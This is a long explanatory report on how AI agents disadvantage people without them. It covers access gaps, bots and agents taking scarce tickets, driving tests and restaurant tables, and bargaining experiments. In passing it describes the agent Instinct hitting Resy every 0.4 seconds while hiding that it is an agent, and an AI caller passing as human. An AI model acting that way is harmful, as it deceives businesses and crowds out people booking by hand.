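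In the Pew survey, 6% of adults aged 65 and over were extremely or very confident in using a chatbot, compared with about three in ten adults under 30. Much of that gap exists because fewer older people use chatbots. Among chatbot users, roughly a quarter of the older group and a little under half of the younger group were this confident.

People with equal access to agents and equal skill could still gain different amounts from them. Bob Lindsey's agent saved him about $500 a year because he had one subscription to cancel and another to bargain down. The same agent would have less to save for a pensioner with no subscriptions. But if she has never claimed a benefit she is entitled to, an agent that finds it could be worth far more to her than Lindsey's was to him.

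### Outside rich countries

In much of the world, the first level of the divide is still the main one. Lubnina cites figures from the UN's International Telecommunication Union showing that 36% of Africans used the internet in 2025, compared with 92% of Europeans. So nearly two thirds of Africans had no way to use an online agent themselves, even a free one.

People who are online may get a worse agent for the same price. Lubnina, drawing on reporting by the news site Rest of World, writes that the language models behind agents work less well in many languages other than English. She attributes this to cultural differences rather than the difficulty of training the models. The meaning of a request can depend on family, community and informal ties, and an agent that misses these defaults to Western habits.

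She also argues that agents generate too much traffic for networks in countries such as Niger and Congo to carry. The figure behind this comes from Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026), which puts the increase at up to 450% per task, or five and a half times the traffic without an agent. That is a maximum, from a company that sells network equipment. The increase may also matter less to users than it seems to, because Muse runs its browser on Meta's own computers. Most of the traffic should therefore pass between data centres, while the user's phone sends and receives short messages. Someone with a poor connection might even find it easier to send one message than to load a dozen slow pages.

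Sellers also need to be set up for agents. Lubnina points out that a market trader needs an online shopfront, stock records and a way to take payment before an agent can buy from them. Where few businesses have these, an agent is of little use. But people without agents also have less to fear there, because other people's agents can't take things that aren't offered online.

ChatGPT use has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, and Sharp and colleagues credit its plain-language interface. This growth is a reason for more hope, but it doesn't show that poorer countries have caught up, because use can grow quickly when it starts from almost nothing.

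### Do the gaps close?

Mobile phones began as a luxury, and now nearly everyone has one. Agents could spread the same way. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to its survey offers a first hint, with four years of figures on the percentage of US adults in each age group who use ChatGPT.

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33 | 43 | 58 | 61 |
| 30–49 | 21 | 27 | 41 | 55 |
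| 50–64 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 37 |
| 65 and over | 4 | 6 | 10 | 19 |

Whether the age gap in ChatGPT use is closing depends on how one measures it. The youngest adults were about eight times as likely as the oldest to use ChatGPT in 2023, and about three times as likely in 2026. The gap grew from 29 percentage points in 2023 to 48 in 2025, then shrank to 42 in 2026. Pew changed its question in 2026, so the recent decline is less certain than the earlier growth. The delay in adoption may be the most useful measure. In 2026, people aged 65 and over had not quite reached the 2023 level of people aged 30 to 49, so they were a little more than three years behind that group.

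If a tool is useful no matter who else has it, people who get it three years late miss three years of convenience. They lose more if others are using it to compete with them for something scarce, and most of that harm can happen before they get access. At the clinic, twenty patients with agents were enough to take every appointment.

Some gaps in access persist for decades after a technology becomes available. More than thirty years after the web opened to the public, DSIT found that internet use in the UK is at 95% overall, but 78% among people aged 75 to 84 and 46% among those aged 85 and over. Today's heavy users will presumably keep their habits as they age, but that won't help people who are 85 now.

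Other gaps narrow in who uses AI but remain in how often people use it, how confident they are with it and how much they say it helps them. In 2024, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By 2026 the gap was 3 points, with 50% of men and 47% of women having used one. But 27% of men and 20% of women used one daily, 22% of men and 15% of women were very or extremely confident using one, and 35% of men and 25% of women said that chatbots helped their productivity, according to Gottfried and colleagues. People were rating themselves, and men may rate themselves more generously.

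Sharp expects something similar to happen with agents, only faster. He told LeadDev that people who can afford to experiment early learn to delegate better, which makes them easier to hire and so gets them more access. Jobs can provide that access. One of Lowman's interns agreed to stay on part-time when he returned to college mainly to keep using the company's Claude Code subscription. There is little evidence yet that such a head start lasts, and it could fade if newer agents take less practice to use.

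### People who can't, people who won't and people who ask someone else

Pew also asked 2,502 people who didn't use chatbots why not. On the face of it, their answers suggest that far more people choose not to use AI than are unable to. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about their personal information for 54%, and distrust of the chatbot's accuracy for 45%. Only 29% said a major reason was that they didn't know how to use one, which works out at about 15% of all American adults. About two thirds of the non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next year.

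The line between the two is less clear than those figures suggest. Respondents could give more than one reason, and it is easier to tell an interviewer "I'm not interested" than "I don't understand". Three in ten adults aged 65 and over had heard nothing at all about chatbots, so they can hardly have decided against using them. Pew did not offer cost as a possible reason. That was sensible for chatbots, since most have a free version, but it means the survey doesn't show how many people the price of a paid agent would deter.

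Worry about privacy could keep more people from agents than from chatbots, since an agent may need access to an inbox and a bank card. But a low opinion of AI doesn't stop people from using it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48% did) and also the most likely to use a chatbot.

People's reasons for staying offline can change as more of life moves online. Ofcom found that 68% of British adults without the internet at home say they have no interest in it or need for it, down from 81% a year earlier, according to the broadband news site ISPreview. Some people may have stopped giving that answer because living without the internet had become harder.

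Many people who stay offline have someone who can do things online for them. DSIT asked adults who didn't use the internet, or who wanted to use it more, what held them back. The most common answer was a lack of skills or knowledge (39%), while 31% said they could ask someone else to do online tasks for them. Only 13% mentioned cost, and 8% said they had nobody to help them.

Agents could make this kind of help much easier to give. Until now, a daughter who wanted to find her mother an appointment had to keep checking the clinic's page herself. With an agent, she sends one message, and her mother gets the benefit of an agent for that errand. The columnist's former nanny got this kind of help when her former employer set up Muse for her. An adviser at a charity such as Citizens Advice could in principle run agents for a dozen clients at once.

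Relying on a relative's agent has drawbacks. When the agent needs approval, it asks the daughter, who may not know which mornings her mother is free. The mother may have to tell her about a rash she would rather keep private, or give her the password to her bank account. She also depends on her daughter having the time, the skill and a good enough agent. Someone whose relatives are also poor or offline is less likely to have a relative with all three, so help from relatives may repeat some of the inequality it relieves.

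## Queues for tickets, appointments and restaurant tables

First come, first served gives out scarce places in the order in which requests arrive. This favours people who can make requests much sooner and more often than others, as some now do with software. The rule still looks even-handed because a clinic or box office considers only when each person asked. Touts have used bots to take concert tickets and driving test slots this way for years. The record for AI agents is shorter, and most of it concerns restaurants.

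Scarce places mostly become available at an announced time, such as noon on a Monday, when several hundred people may already have the page open. Someone who needs twenty seconds to pick a time and type her name loses to software that needs one second. The other places become available one at a time and unpredictably, when somebody cancels, and go to whoever looks next.

An agent that checks for cancellations more often than a person does will usually find a free place first. Suppose the agent checks every *a* seconds and the person every *b* seconds. After a place comes free, the agent finds it in *a*/2 seconds on average. The person's next check is equally likely to fall at any point in the next *b* seconds, so the chance that she checks before the agent does is *a*/(2*b*).

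In 2026 an agent checked for a table at a New York restaurant about 200 times an hour, or once every 18 seconds, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. A person competing with that agent who checked every twelve hours would get one cancellation in 4,800. If she checked every hour, day and night, she would get one in 400. Even if the agent were slowed to one check every ten minutes, a person who checked twice a day would get only one in 144.

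### A hundred places for a thousand people

In a larger version of the clinic example, 1,000 people want 100 places, and each has a 10% chance if everyone books by hand. If 50 of them get agents that always win, the other 950 compete for the remaining 50 places, and their chance falls to 5.3%. With 90 agent users, the other 910 people compete for 10 places and have a 1.1% chance. With 100 agent users, everyone else has no chance. In general, if *A* of *N* people have such agents and there are *S* places, the others' chance is (*S* − *A*)/(*N* − *A*) when *A* is at most *S*, and zero when *A* is larger.

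As at the clinic, the first agent user barely affects anyone else, lowering each of the other 999 people's chances by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But 100 agent users together leave the other 900 people with no chance. This is aggregate harm, which many acts cause together although each causes little or none alone. If one of the 100 agent users had searched by hand instead, each of the 901 people searching by hand would have had about a 0.1% chance.

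Once everyone has an agent, the odds return to 10%, but unless the agents are free, people now pay for those odds. Spot, a service that helps people get hard-to-book tables, charges $15 a month for its cheapest plan, according to Ynet. At that price, the thousand people would together spend $15,000 a month for the same odds they used to have for free.

So far, each agent has won every time and taken one place. In the next table, there are still 50 agent users and 950 other people, but the agents behave differently.

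| What the 50 agent users do | Places left for the others | The others' chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes one place | 50 | 5.3% |
| Each tries for one place, and four in ten fail | 70 | 7.4% |
| Each takes two places and keeps both | 0 | 0% |
| Each takes two places and gives one back, half of them too late | 25 | 2.6% |

Unreliable agents do less damage, and many agents are currently unreliable. But a user who runs two agents, or one agent with two accounts, does as much damage as two users. The last row describes people who book two evenings and decide later which one suits them. Unlike speed, which only changes who gets the places, speculative booking like this can also waste some. Of the 50 places these people give back, 25 come too late for anyone to use, so only 75 people get a place instead of 100.

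### Concert tickets

In December 2014, a broker used a bot to buy 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in under a minute, according to *Obstructed View* (2016), a report by the New York Attorney General. The seller had advertised a limit of four tickets per customer, so the broker bought as many as 253 customers could have bought within the limit. By the end of the day, that broker and one other had more than 15,000 tickets to the band's North American shows.

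The Attorney General's report also shows that bots were only part of the problem. At the most popular concerts, fewer than half of the tickets went on general sale. Artists, venues and promoters kept some for insiders and sold others early to groups such as holders of certain credit cards, so fans who blamed bots may have been competing for the few tickets left.

Congress outlawed the practice in 2016 with the BOTS Act, which bans getting around a ticket seller's security measures and purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rarely used the law until 2025. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a reseller in Maryland, which disputed the claims. The FTC alleged that the company had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a single Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per customer. The average was 5.6 tickets per account, so an account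 could look like an ordinary fan's while the company far exceeded the limit. In such a case, having many accounts helps a reseller at least as much as speed does.

A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. According to their complaint, an internal review had found that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets. They alleged that Ticketmaster tolerated this because it also earned fees when brokers resold the tickets on its site. If that is right, the company had a reason not to protect ordinary buyers, and better detection alone would not have helped them. Ticketmaster told US senators in October 2025 that it would stop resellers from running multiple accounts. The British government announced in November 2025 that it would ban resale above the original price.

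Many sellers now put customers into a virtual waiting room before a sale. In LBC's *Bots are destroying one of Britain's last great institutions*, Benjamin Barrier, a co-founder of DataDome, a security company that sells the remedy he recommends, argues that most of these rooms check a visitor only once, on entry. A bot that imitates a person's mouse movements well enough to pass that check can wait in line with everyone else. He adds that some sites, in trying to keep bots out, mistake real customers for bots, which would hurt people without agents a second time. DataDome counted over 17 billion requests, or individual messages to websites, from AI agents in the second quarter of 2026, a 45% increase. An agent can send thousands of requests on a single errand, so the figure doesn't show how many people used agents or whether they got tickets.

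No published figures appear to break down the fans who lost out to ticket bots by age, income or disability. Resale prices suggest that people with less money did worse, since fans who missed the sale could still go if they could pay the mark-up, but nobody has tested this inference against data on the fans themselves.

### Driving tests and visa appointments

Learner drivers in Great Britain have to pass a practical test with a government examiner, and since the pandemic there have been too few examiners. The National Audit Office (2025), which scrutinises public spending, found in *Investigation into car driving tests* that learners waited an average of 22 weeks in September 2025, up from about five weeks in February 2020. Resellers were charging up to £500 for a test that officially cost £62 on a weekday.

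The booking system let instructors and booking firms arrange tests for learners and later swap one learner for another, so resellers could hold a test under one person's name and pass it to whoever paid. Bots made this easier by checking for cancellations. Other firms held no tests but charged learners for an app that checked for earlier dates, much as an AI agent does now.

In 2026 the government changed the rules so that only the learner could book or change a driving test. It also cut the number of changes allowed from six to two and limited moves to nearby test centres. These rules make tests harder to hold and resell. They do less to reduce the advantage of speed, since software can still watch for cancellations for a learner who books in her own name. They also add no examiners, so they can change who waits more easily than how long people wait on average. A learner who used to leave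 the booking to her instructor now has to manage it herself or find someone to help her.

Most learner drivers are young, and probably few of them found the booking page hard to use. They lost out because they had neither a bot nor £500, which suggests that digital skill gives little protection against faster software. The waiting times and resale prices don't show how much the learners who paid were earning, or how many others delayed taking a job because they couldn't drive to it.

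Bots have also taken immigration and visa appointments, where the people who miss out have more to lose. In May 2023, Spanish police announced 69 arrests over a network that used a bot to take nearly all the online appointments foreigners needed for their papers. The network sold the appointments, which were free, for between €30 and €200. In March 2025, the US embassy in India cancelled about 2,000 visa appointments that it said bots had made. Neither announcement gave figures on which applicants missed out.

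Someone who can't get an appointment to renew her residence permit may lose the right to work, no matter how many other people are in the same position. Sen described this kind of absolute loss from falling behind others, and it makes bots that take appointments at public offices a more serious problem than bots that buy event tickets.

### Resy and the investor's agent

The best-known case so far of an AI agent in a queue is from the late summer of 2026, when a venture investor asked an agent called Instinct to get him a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan steakhouse that takes bookings through the reservation service Resy. *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*, by Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, explains that users send Instinct text messages and that, like Muse, it works through a browser in the cloud, using their passwords. Instinct doesn't tell websites that it is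 an agent. In September it was invitation-only and reportedly had over 100,000 users.

Instinct was the agent that checked about 200 times an hour. Ynet reports that when the restaurant released new tables, Instinct checked every 0.4 seconds, a rate of 9,000 checks an hour. Resy closed the investor's account, and he found out only when he tried to book a meal with his parents. Resy later restored the account.

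The investor's agent checked far more often than anyone could by hand, but his account was blocked and he got no table. The case shows that people who use agents can lose the ordinary access that people without agents still have, and it gives little support to the assumption that the fastest agent wins. Fingerprint observes that an agent on such an errand looks to a website like "a very fast stranger", which makes it hard to tell a real customer from a tout.

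Resy lets people book through ChatGPT and Claude, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, but says that it restricts other agents to protect its security and avoid overloading its systems. Other companies also admit some agents and restrict others. The review site Yelp, for example, admits agents only under a paid licence, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which retells a report by The Verge. So whether an agent can book a table may depend on its maker's agreement with the booking site, which users may not know about when they choose an agent. People without agents might find approved agents easier to compete with than Instinct was, because the booking site can limit how often approved agents check for tables.

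Diners have reported losing tables while trying to book them. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes trying to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco just as the restaurant released its tables at noon. Every slot he chose was already gone, and within about 90 seconds a whole month was full. When another restaurant in the city announced a one-night pizza event, a customer with a table already in her online basket lost it within two seconds.

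Barmann found it hard to believe that people had done all of this by hand, but they could have. If a thousand people are waiting for bookings to open at noon and there are a few hundred tables, they can book every table by hand in a minute and a half. Even if software was involved, it may have been a tout's conventional bot rather than an AI agent. A restaurant could settle the question by counting how many of the accounts that got tables had behaved like software, but the reports from San Francisco include no such count.

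Surveys don't show whether people with AI agents are taking tables from people without them, either. In a survey by the booking service OpenTable, cited by Ynet, 44% of Americans said they planned to use AI more in 2026 to find restaurants and book tables. According to figures quoted by Resy, 20% of diners already use AI to look up information about venues, rising to 40% among Generation Z. These figures cover plans and searches for information, not tables actually booked with AI.

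### Empty tables

Restaurants also have reason to object to bots, because many of the tables that bots book stay empty. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* reports that between April and October 2024, bots and brokers missed their reservations four times as often as Resy's users overall, and cancelled within 24 hours of the meal twice as often. Angie Rito and Scott Tacinelli, who own a 50-seat restaurant in New York, explain that resellers who can't find a buyer leave the table empty, often when it is too late for anyone else to take it.

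Resy's ratios may be too high. The company identifies suspicious accounts partly through reports from restaurants, and a host is more likely to report a customer who never came than one who ate and paid. The figures also date from before agents like Muse. A person who uses an agent to book a dinner they want has no reason to leave the table empty, unless they have booked several restaurants and plan to choose on the night.

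Barmann reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the restaurant Golden Steer in New York, says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and to contain errors. For example, a party of two may arrive to find a table reserved for five. This is one owner's impression, but such errors matter to people without agents, who could have had the three empty seats.

Restaurants have responded with measures that affect all their customers. Double Chicken Please, a New York bar, introduced a booking fee of $2.50 a person, limited how many bookings one guest could hold and began checking identification at the door. Its co-founder Faye Chen told Resy that fraudulent bookings then fell. A couple who book by hand now pay $5 more, but that may be worth it if they had no chance of getting a table before.

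The owners of Fù Huì Huá, an eight-seat restaurant in San Francisco that serves only about 64 people a week, noticed that several accounts were using the same credit card number and that diners' names didn't match their bookings. They spent hours comparing names and refunding people who had paid in advance. In September 2026 they replaced their Friday-evening release of reservations with a random draw, according to World Journal's *防AI搶位 金山名店改抽籤預訂 避免第三方轉售牟利* ("San Francisco restaurant switches to a lottery to stop AI grabbing seats").

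### London restaurants go back to the telephone

Meta launched Muse in Britain in the last week of November 2026. The Guardian reported that week that London restaurateurs were turning to the telephone to avoid AI agents. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the French restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself every day from 11 a.m., according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet that retold the story. One recent caller sounded human but slightly wrong. Strauss asked if it was a bot, and when it answered, "Yes this is an AI booking process" (Faisal 2026, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*), he told it never to call again.

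Kowalski (2026) notes in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* that nobody has confirmed the caller was Muse. But according to Meta's help page, Muse can make up to 20 calls a day, so taking bookings by phone does not by itself keep agents out.

The telephone takes away most of an agent's speed advantage. A person who answers one line and spends three minutes on each call can take only 20 calls an hour, so an agent that can send a website 200 requests an hour gains nothing from that speed on the phone. But an agent can keep redialling an engaged number long after a person would give up, and if hundreds of agents did so, people would struggle to get through. Strauss can ask callers whether they are bots and hang up on those that say yes, but this only works if the bots answer honestly.

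Jeremy King says he is making his three London restaurants, which include Simpson's in the Strand, "more analogue". Guests will find it much easier to get a table by phoning, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart. This favours people without agents, including those who have no smartphone or who give up on booking sites, over people who leave booking to software. It also runs against the expectation that businesses will redesign themselves around customers who have agents.

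Booking by telephone suits some people without agents better than others. A teacher can't ring at 11 in the morning, and a deaf person may depend on the website. A restaurateur who answers the phone can also favour the callers he knows. Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to get them good tables, told The Guardian that clients come to her because she has personal relationships with restaurants. A return to telephone booking should therefore help her business.

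It is also unclear how widespread the return to phone booking is. The Insider writes that British restaurant owners increasingly take bookings by phone, but its named examples are a few well-known places in London. Strauss still takes online bookings, and said only that he would stop if he could. Larger companies are moving the other way. Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet have agreed to make their websites or apps easier for Muse to use. They can do so because a supermarket seldom runs out of anything for a month, and an agent that buys a kettle doesn't stop another customer from buying one.

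Other changes to online booking could help people who have no agent of their own. City AM's *Google comes for Opentable with AI that books your dinner* reports that Google's search engine in Britain now lets anyone describe the meal they want and see which restaurants have a table free. A user can find a quiet place with a table on Friday without a new account or subscription. The search tool should make little difference for a restaurant that fills up in 90 seconds, because the user still has to be searching at the right moment.

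### Booking clubs and credit cards

On Resy, which blocked the investor's agent for checking too often, some diners can pay to get ahead of the queue. American Express bought Resy in 2019, and its cardholders who pay $325 a year or more get early and sometimes exclusive access to sought-after tables, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

Dorsia, a membership club, charges between $200 and $25,000 a year for access to restaurants such as Carbone in New York. It had 30,000 paying members in March 2026, according to Valinsky's *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down*. Members must also prepay a minimum amount towards each meal, which can be thousands of dollars. Restaurants like this because customers who have prepaid usually come.

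The effect on everyone else depends on where the club's tables come from. Suppose a restaurant sets aside 30 of its 100 tables for members, and the same 1,000 people as before want the remaining 70. Their chance falls from 10% to 7%, even if nobody uses an agent or bot. If the 30 tables would otherwise have been empty, nobody loses. Empty tables are presumably rare at the restaurants Dorsia advertises. Dorsia's founder, Marc Lotenberg, told CNN that hard-to-get tables often appear on several platforms at once, including the delivery company DoorDash's. A person searching by hand then has to watch several apps to have the same chance that one app used to give her.

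Clubs complicate the case for blocking agents. A restaurant that blocks free agents but gives tables to Dorsia and to cardholders stops its ordinary customers from using agents to get ahead of one another, while preserving the advantage of the wealthy. For someone who can't pay $200 a year, a free agent might have been the only way to compete. But Adlan Jackson expects that a search as heavy as the investor's would need a premium AI subscription (Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*). If he is right, agents that can get tables at the most popular restaurants could become one more thing that people with money buy.

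### Were queues ever fair?

Queues have always favoured people with time to wait. A retired man can reload a booking page at noon, when a nurse who works nights is asleep. An agent would give the nurse a chance, so it is misleading to treat the old queue as fair and blame agents for making it unfair. This objection holds for the nurse and for many people like her.

But people without money could also use their time to compete. A retired man on a small pension could get a restaurant table, or an early driving test for his granddaughter, by checking every hour when a busy lawyer would have given up. Once the lawyer has an agent that checks every 18 seconds, the retired man's patience gives him almost no advantage. Agents therefore help people who are short of time and able to use one, at the expense of people whose main advantage was having time. Nobody has measured which group is larger or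 poorer.

Economists often defend resale by arguing that it moves a place to whoever values it most. A first-come, first-served queue treats a couple celebrating their fortieth anniversary the same as someone who booked out of boredom, whereas a resale price favours, up to a point, the people who want the table more. Resale also helps people who find out late that they need something. A learner driver who gets a job offer that requires a licence may be glad to find a driving test for next week at any price.

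How much people will pay for something depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want it. The Hustle's *In the battle for restaurant reservations, it's diners vs. bots* found a Saturday table for two at Semma, an Indian restaurant in New York, on sale for $480, not including food. That is nearly half a week's income for a household at the top of Pew's lower-income tier, but about a sixth of a week's income for one at the bottom of the upper tier. The richer household may therefore buy the table even if it wants the dinner less. Similarly, when a driving test sells for £500, the learner who needs the licence for work may be the one who can't pay.

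Resale prices don't encourage restaurants to add tables, as high prices for something scarce usually would, because the restaurant gets none of the money. Appointment Trader, a site where people buy and sell reservations, keeps between 20% and 30% of each sale, according to The Hustle, and the seller keeps the rest. Some bookings that touts hold never reach anyone who values them, as Rito and Tacinelli see when a reseller finds no buyer.

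ResX, a reservation exchange that The Hustle describes, mostly avoids favouring people with more money. Its users swap reservations for tokens that they can put towards another booking, so someone with an unwanted table can get a better one without paying cash, although access to the "premium" restaurants costs $10 a month. Users need a reservation to swap, so the exchange doesn't help people who never got one.

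A restaurant that wants to serve whoever pays most can raise its prices or join Dorsia, and keep at least some of the money. A public office that charges every learner driver £62 has decided not to sell tests to the highest bidder, but resellers do so anyway for their own profit.

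## Bargaining, pricing and trading against automated rivals

A person without an agent can also lose money to people who have one, even when being first doesn't matter. A seller's agent may bargain with her directly, or a shop may change its prices because so many of its other customers have agents, and she pays the new price even if she never deals with an agent. Research on bargaining has grown quickly since 2025, but most of it studies agents bargaining with each other. Economists worked out the main possibilities for pricing long before AI agents existed. Stock exchanges have the longest record of ordinary people trading alongside much faster machines.

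### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell its employees' belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 people in the San Francisco office volunteered, and each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers on the company's messaging system, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

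Those deals came from one of four parallel markets with the same participants. The other three existed only for research. In two of the four, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant was randomly assigned either Opus or Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, and nobody knew which they had. Because the assignment was random, the results don't simply reflect keener traders choosing better agents.

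Participants closed about two more deals with Opus as their agent than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus also seemed more likely to sell an item, but that difference may have been due to chance.

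The participants hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw both sets of results, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They were ranking whole bundles of goods, though, and someone might reasonably prefer a snowboard bought at a bad price to a lamp bought at a good one.

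The volunteers were employees of an AI company who were happy to let software sell their things. The sums were small, and everyone was trading with colleagues. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the more capable one gets better deals. It notes that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals in the first place.

The main limitation of Project Deal is that everyone bargained through an agent, so the experiment measures the disadvantage of having a weak agent, not of having none. Someone bargaining for herself might do worse than Haiku because she would have to read more than 500 listings. She might also do better because she knows what she wants, whereas one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

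### What a weak agent costs

An earlier simulation also found that weaker agents get worse deals, although the loss to buyers was smaller. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronic devices, vehicles and houses at real retail prices. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its own budget. Compared with prices in matches between two strong agents, a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more when buying and got 7% to 14% less when selling. Expensive houses dominate these averages, so the percentages for cars and phones could be quite different.

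Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Agents made this mistake only when the budget was below the retail price, so it would mostly hurt people who were short of money. When the budget was generous, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. The strongest models never overpaid like this, and they exceeded their budgets much less often. All nine models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current free agents may well be better than the best of them.

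A model's price may also be a poor guide to how well it bargains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of who gained than the model's capability. How patient the agents were instructed to be had the most influence on how they split the gains. Such an instruction costs nothing, so a free agent could sometimes do as well as an expensive one. But the best instruction depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, and few people would know which to choose.

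### Knowing how to instruct an agent

Differences between users can matter more than differences between models. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write both buyer and seller instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 by trading the car in, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide, and neither side gained anything if they failed to agree. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned more if their agents did well. For comparison, other people bargained over the same car directly.

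According to notes that Bronevetsky (2026) published after a talk by Imas, people who bargained directly most often agreed on an even split. Results were, if anything, more spread out when agents did the bargaining. Bronevetsky reports that differences between the people who instructed the agents accounted for 73% of the variation. Measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience accounted for about 17%, even though the agents knew nothing about those people.

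*Agentic Interactions* (2026) introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goals, and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. Machine fluency need not favour the people who already do well. Gender affected results in opposite directions when people bargained in person and when they used agents, so some people who lose out in person may gain by sending an agent.

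Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. In Project Deal the model mattered, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The results may differ because of how the agents got their instructions. Anthropic based its agents' instructions on interviews, so its volunteers didn't have to write a strategy, while the people bargaining over the Camry had to write a complete one. If this explanation is right, an agent that asks its user good questions could make machine fluency much less important. The explanation is still a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their models, goods and participants.

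Companies have more opportunity than consumers to learn which bargaining tactics work. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). MIT Sloan also reports that MIT researchers ran a competition with entrants from more than 40 countries and over 180,000 negotiations between agents. They found that some classic principles of human bargaining still worked, as did new tactics that work only between agents. A company that makes thousands of deals a month can run such tests on its own customers. Someone who buys a car every eight years makes too few deals to run them herself, although the company that makes her agent could do it for her.

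### People who bargain by hand

People who bargain for themselves alongside agents don't always lose. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both can gain by trading it. In one version of the game, players could hand any turn to an agent, and the others couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had made an offer.

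Players who bargained by hand gained 21.6% more when other players used agents. The agents proposed trades that created more value in total, and the people who traded with them got part of it. People also proposed better trades themselves in these games than in games where AI only gave advice.

There are several reasons to be cautious about that figure. Groups with access to the agent gained about 16% more overall than groups in an earlier experiment without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Every player in the game also had access to the agent and chose when to use it, and players may have gone without it on turns when they already saw a good trade.

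Chip trading also differs from haggling over a price because a good chip trade leaves both players better off, whereas every dollar the buyer of the Camry saves is a dollar less for the seller. An agent that helps the other side in the chip game could therefore still be a hard opponent over a car. Settling this would take an experiment in which people bargain over a price without an agent's help, some against agents and some against other people. Imas's slides list bargaining between agents and people as the next phase of research.

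People might have found the models of 2024 easy to bargain against, because the models gave way readily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people and models played a similar chip game in separate groups. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and groups of models 62%. The models made generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people held out more for trades that looked fair. However, a program written specially for this game reached up to 80% by making selfish offers, many of which the others rejected, so a company that wants a tougher agent can probably get one.

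People may also give up some of the benefit of an agent by keeping control of it. After playing with three kinds of AI help, 44% of the players in *Choose Your Agent* preferred an adviser that suggested moves for them to approve, and 19% preferred the agent that acted alone. But groups with the adviser did no better than groups without AI, because players often changed or ignored its suggestions. They had only 60 seconds a turn and spent about ten seconds waiting for the AI, so people with more time might use advice better. Approving each offer for a car or a flat also protects the buyer from the kind of overspending seen in the shopping simulation.

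### When other people's agents lower prices for everyone

Most shopping involves no haggling. A shop charges every customer the same price, whether or not they have an agent. Other people's agents can then help customers who have none, because the shop has to lower its price for everyone to win those people's business.

In *A Model of Sales* (1980), the economist Hal Varian describes a market in which only some shoppers know every shop's price. They buy from the cheapest shop, while the others pick a shop at random and buy unless the price is more than the product is worth to them. If every shop charged the same price, any of them could cut it slightly and win all the informed shoppers. But if prices fell to cost, a shop would do better to lose the informed shoppers and charge the others as much as they would pay. No single price is stable, so shops keep changing their prices unpredictably,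 much as real shops hold sales.

In an invented example, two shops sell a kettle that costs them $20, and nobody will pay more than $60. A shop can always charge $60 and make $40 from each shopper without an agent who walks in. In equilibrium, where neither shop can gain by changing how it sets prices, every price a shop charges must therefore earn it the same average profit as charging $60. If a share *s* of shoppers have agents that find the lowest price, the two shops together make 40(1 − *s*) dollars per shopper, and the average price paid is 20 + 40(1 − *s*) dollars. The full solution also gives separate average prices for shoppers with and without agents.

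| Shoppers with agents | Price with an agent | Price without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $60 |
| 25% | $48 | $51 |
| 50% | $38 | $42 |
| 75% | $29 | $33 |
| 100% | $20 | – |

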